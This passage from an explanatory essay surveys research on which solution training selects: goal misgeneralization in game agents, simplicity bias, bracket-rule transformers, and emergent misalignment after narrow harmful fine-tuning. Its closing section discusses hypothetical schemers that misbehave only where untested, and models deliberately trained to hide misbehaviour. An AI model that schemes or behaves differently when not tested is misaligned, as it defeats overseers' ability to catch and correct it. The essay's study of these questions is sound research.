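Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A vast number of rules fit those levels but ignore the coin elsewhere, such as "get the coin if it is near the right-hand end, and otherwise go right". Training didn't produce any of these rules, so the number of bad rules that fit was a poor guide to the outcome.

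Variety didn't work as quickly in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. At first, the cheese was always in the top right corner. As Langosco and colleagues spread it over a larger region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always led to the cheese. Wang and Murfet suggest that free energy might explain such cases, since the posterior can put more weight on a simple policy that earns less reward than on a complex one that earns more.

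A second maze experiment resembles the earlier example of a network that could sort shapes by colour or by form. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the inductive bias.

### How more data changes the cue

Networks don't always keep the simplest cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict how much data it takes to make a network switch. They assume that training picks the solution with the shortest total description. A more complex solution should then take over when the number of training examples reaches

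difference in model cost / difference in loss per example.

Suppose colour predicts an image's label 75% of the time and the digit's shape predicts it perfectly. Given the colour, specifying the label still takes about 0.81 bits, so using the shape instead saves that much per label. If the shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour (an invented figure), the network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 images, when the total saving exceeds 2,000 bits. If the colour is right 90% of the time, the saving falls to 0.47 bits per label and the switch should come at about 4,300 images.

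Marty and colleagues measured the model cost as the prequential regret described earlier, using data in which only one cue was informative. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

The theory was tested on small networks that had to tell whether a digit was below 5. In one set of experiments, colour was a simple but unreliable cue and shape was a reliable one. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

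In the other set, the researchers made the labels noisy, so shape predicted only 85% of them. A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels indicated which of two colour codes applied to the image. Colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, but to use them, a network had to memorise up to 100 watermarks for each code. The networks relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. More data made them depend on a cue that would fail on images with new watermarks. They switched later when there were more watermarks to memorise.

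Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the networks changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The theory predicts what happens when the cues compete, but it can't be used to determine in advance which cue is simple, because each cue's simplicity is measured by training the same kind of network on that cue alone.

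All these switches require one solution to fit the data better than the other. If two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts that the one with the lower complexity penalty wins, however much data there is.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

In a task with brackets, the two solutions come closer to fitting the training data equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

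| String | Equal count? | Properly nested? | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | training |
|(( | no | no | training |
| ))(( | yes | no | testing only |

All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training. On the 1,000 test strings, most transformers followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. Neither rule was simpler for every network, and which one a transformer learned depended on its number of layers, the weight decay and the random seed. Transformers with one layer never learned nesting, and those with two layers learned it more often than those with three. Weight decay made counting more common in transformers with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two.

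Some one-layer transformers trained without weight decay instead accepted a test string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on the training data, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early and later suppressed it, but only on strings like those in training. Other one-layer transformers seemed to use the same rule before they switched to counting. If the suppression explanation is right, this is a small case of path dependence.

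The researchers could often tell which solution a transformer had learned without using the test strings. If its attention tracked the nesting of ordinary training strings, the transformer usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings too. Some of the attention heads that tracked nesting worked against the rule, so a head could help identify the solution without implementing it.

Wang and Murfet used the same task to test whether the learning coefficient λ could help them control which rule training finds. When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. They therefore looked for training data that would change the λ of one rule more than that of the other:

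1. They took 30 of the trained transformers and 1,024 training strings, and estimated how much giving each string more weight would raise or lower λ at each transformer.
2. They compared the three transformers that followed the nesting rule most closely with three that counted, and picked out the strings with the largest differences.
3. They generated many more strings of the same types and put them into the training data in place of ordinary strings that should be rejected.
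4. They trained 100 new transformers on each version of the data.

The strings predicted to raise λ for nesting were "almost nested", such as (()))), a valid string followed by two extra closing brackets. Those predicted to raise λ for counting were "almost equal", such as ))()(), whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data still didn't show which rule was right.

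After training on the original data, the transformers correctly rejected an average of 31.0% of the test strings under the nesting rule. After training with almost nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 transformers counted. After training with almost equal strings, the average rose to 49.7%. Both changes were in the predicted direction.

The measurements of λ only partly support the explanation. As intended, almost nested strings raised λ for transformers that used nesting and hardly changed it for those that counted. Almost equal strings were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and by more for nesting. The formula depends only on the difference between the two λ values, so the result is still consistent with the theory, although the difference did not arise in the way Wang and Murfet had planned. They suggest that the changes to the data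 were too large for their estimates, which assume tiny changes. The almost nested strings replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 training strings that should be rejected, although only about 1 random string in 200 is of this type.

The λ estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. With the settings used here, they mainly count directions in which the loss has curvature above about 5, according to the earlier calculation for a quadratic bowl. The new strings could also have affected training in other ways, for example by changing which rule the transformers learned first. A dataset that altered as many strings without changing the gap in λ would help separate these explanations. Even so, the experiment shows that developers can sometimes change which solution training finds by using only examples on which both solutions agree.

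### Harmful advice on one subject or on all

Researchers have also compared two solutions in large language models. If developers fine-tune a safety-trained model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, it may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. A model could fit the medical data by giving harmful answers in general or only about medicine.

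Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared the general and narrow solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they penalized KL divergence between the model's answers on other subjects and those it gave before fine-tuning. They found the general solution more efficient, meaning it reached a lower loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, because disturbing it raised the loss less. Stability is related to local volume, but they did not estimate a volume. The general solution also fits the data more easily, so its advantage isn't purely simplicity.

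Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a less misaligned solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. A schedule that found a good alternative would have produced a run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than some other run. On the largest sets of questions, the biggest alignment advantage of this kind was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. With only 24 questions it reached 17 points, but in the larger sets it shrank as the researchers added questions, so most of it was probably noise. In general, the runs that fit the financial data better were more misaligned.

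This agrees with the finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach, but it is a weak test. Zhang and colleagues tried these schedules with only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have ended at the same minimum.

The general solution may also be less general than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. This may overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and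 reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though they found the pattern in many other layers too.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They then compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Different harmful datasets therefore don't all lead to one general solution, and comparing only "general" and "narrow" solutions leaves out many possibilities in between.

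Some of the effect may have little to do with harmful content. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more. Further training may weaken what a model learned in safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, further fine-tuning could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested. It pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one and measures capability alongside misalignment, so that a model that has only become less capable doesn't count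 as misaligned.

### Misaligned models that don't hide it

None of these experiments shows training picking a schemer over another solution. The agent that runs past the coin isn't pretending to want it, and a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. The poisoned networks described earlier also fail openly on test images, whereas a schemer would try to pass such tests.

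The comparison between general and narrow misalignment is still relevant to one part of the argument, because both a schemer and a model that gives harmful advice only about medicine have to behave differently in different situations. If such conditional behaviour is hard to learn in training, that counts somewhat against schemers. But the medical model has to learn a boundary between medicine and other topics, which ordinary fine-tuning does not push it to do, while a schemer's planner could work out when to misbehave.

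Safety training can also act like the KL penalty. If developers penalise harmful answers on every subject they test, the general solution fits badly, but a model that misbehaves only where nobody tests it is not penalised. The narrow solution was hard to find when nothing penalised the general one, so the experiment is poor evidence about which solution training would find when developers penalise the general one.

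A more direct test would estimate the volume or λ around each of two models with equal training loss, one of which hides a behaviour. There appear to be no published λ estimates for models trained to hide a behaviour. The closest work is EleutherAI's largely unsuccessful weight-noise test on the *Poser* models, whose developers deliberately trained them to misbehave. To learn how often ordinary training produces a schemer, researchers would also need a task on which ordinary training sometimes produces one.
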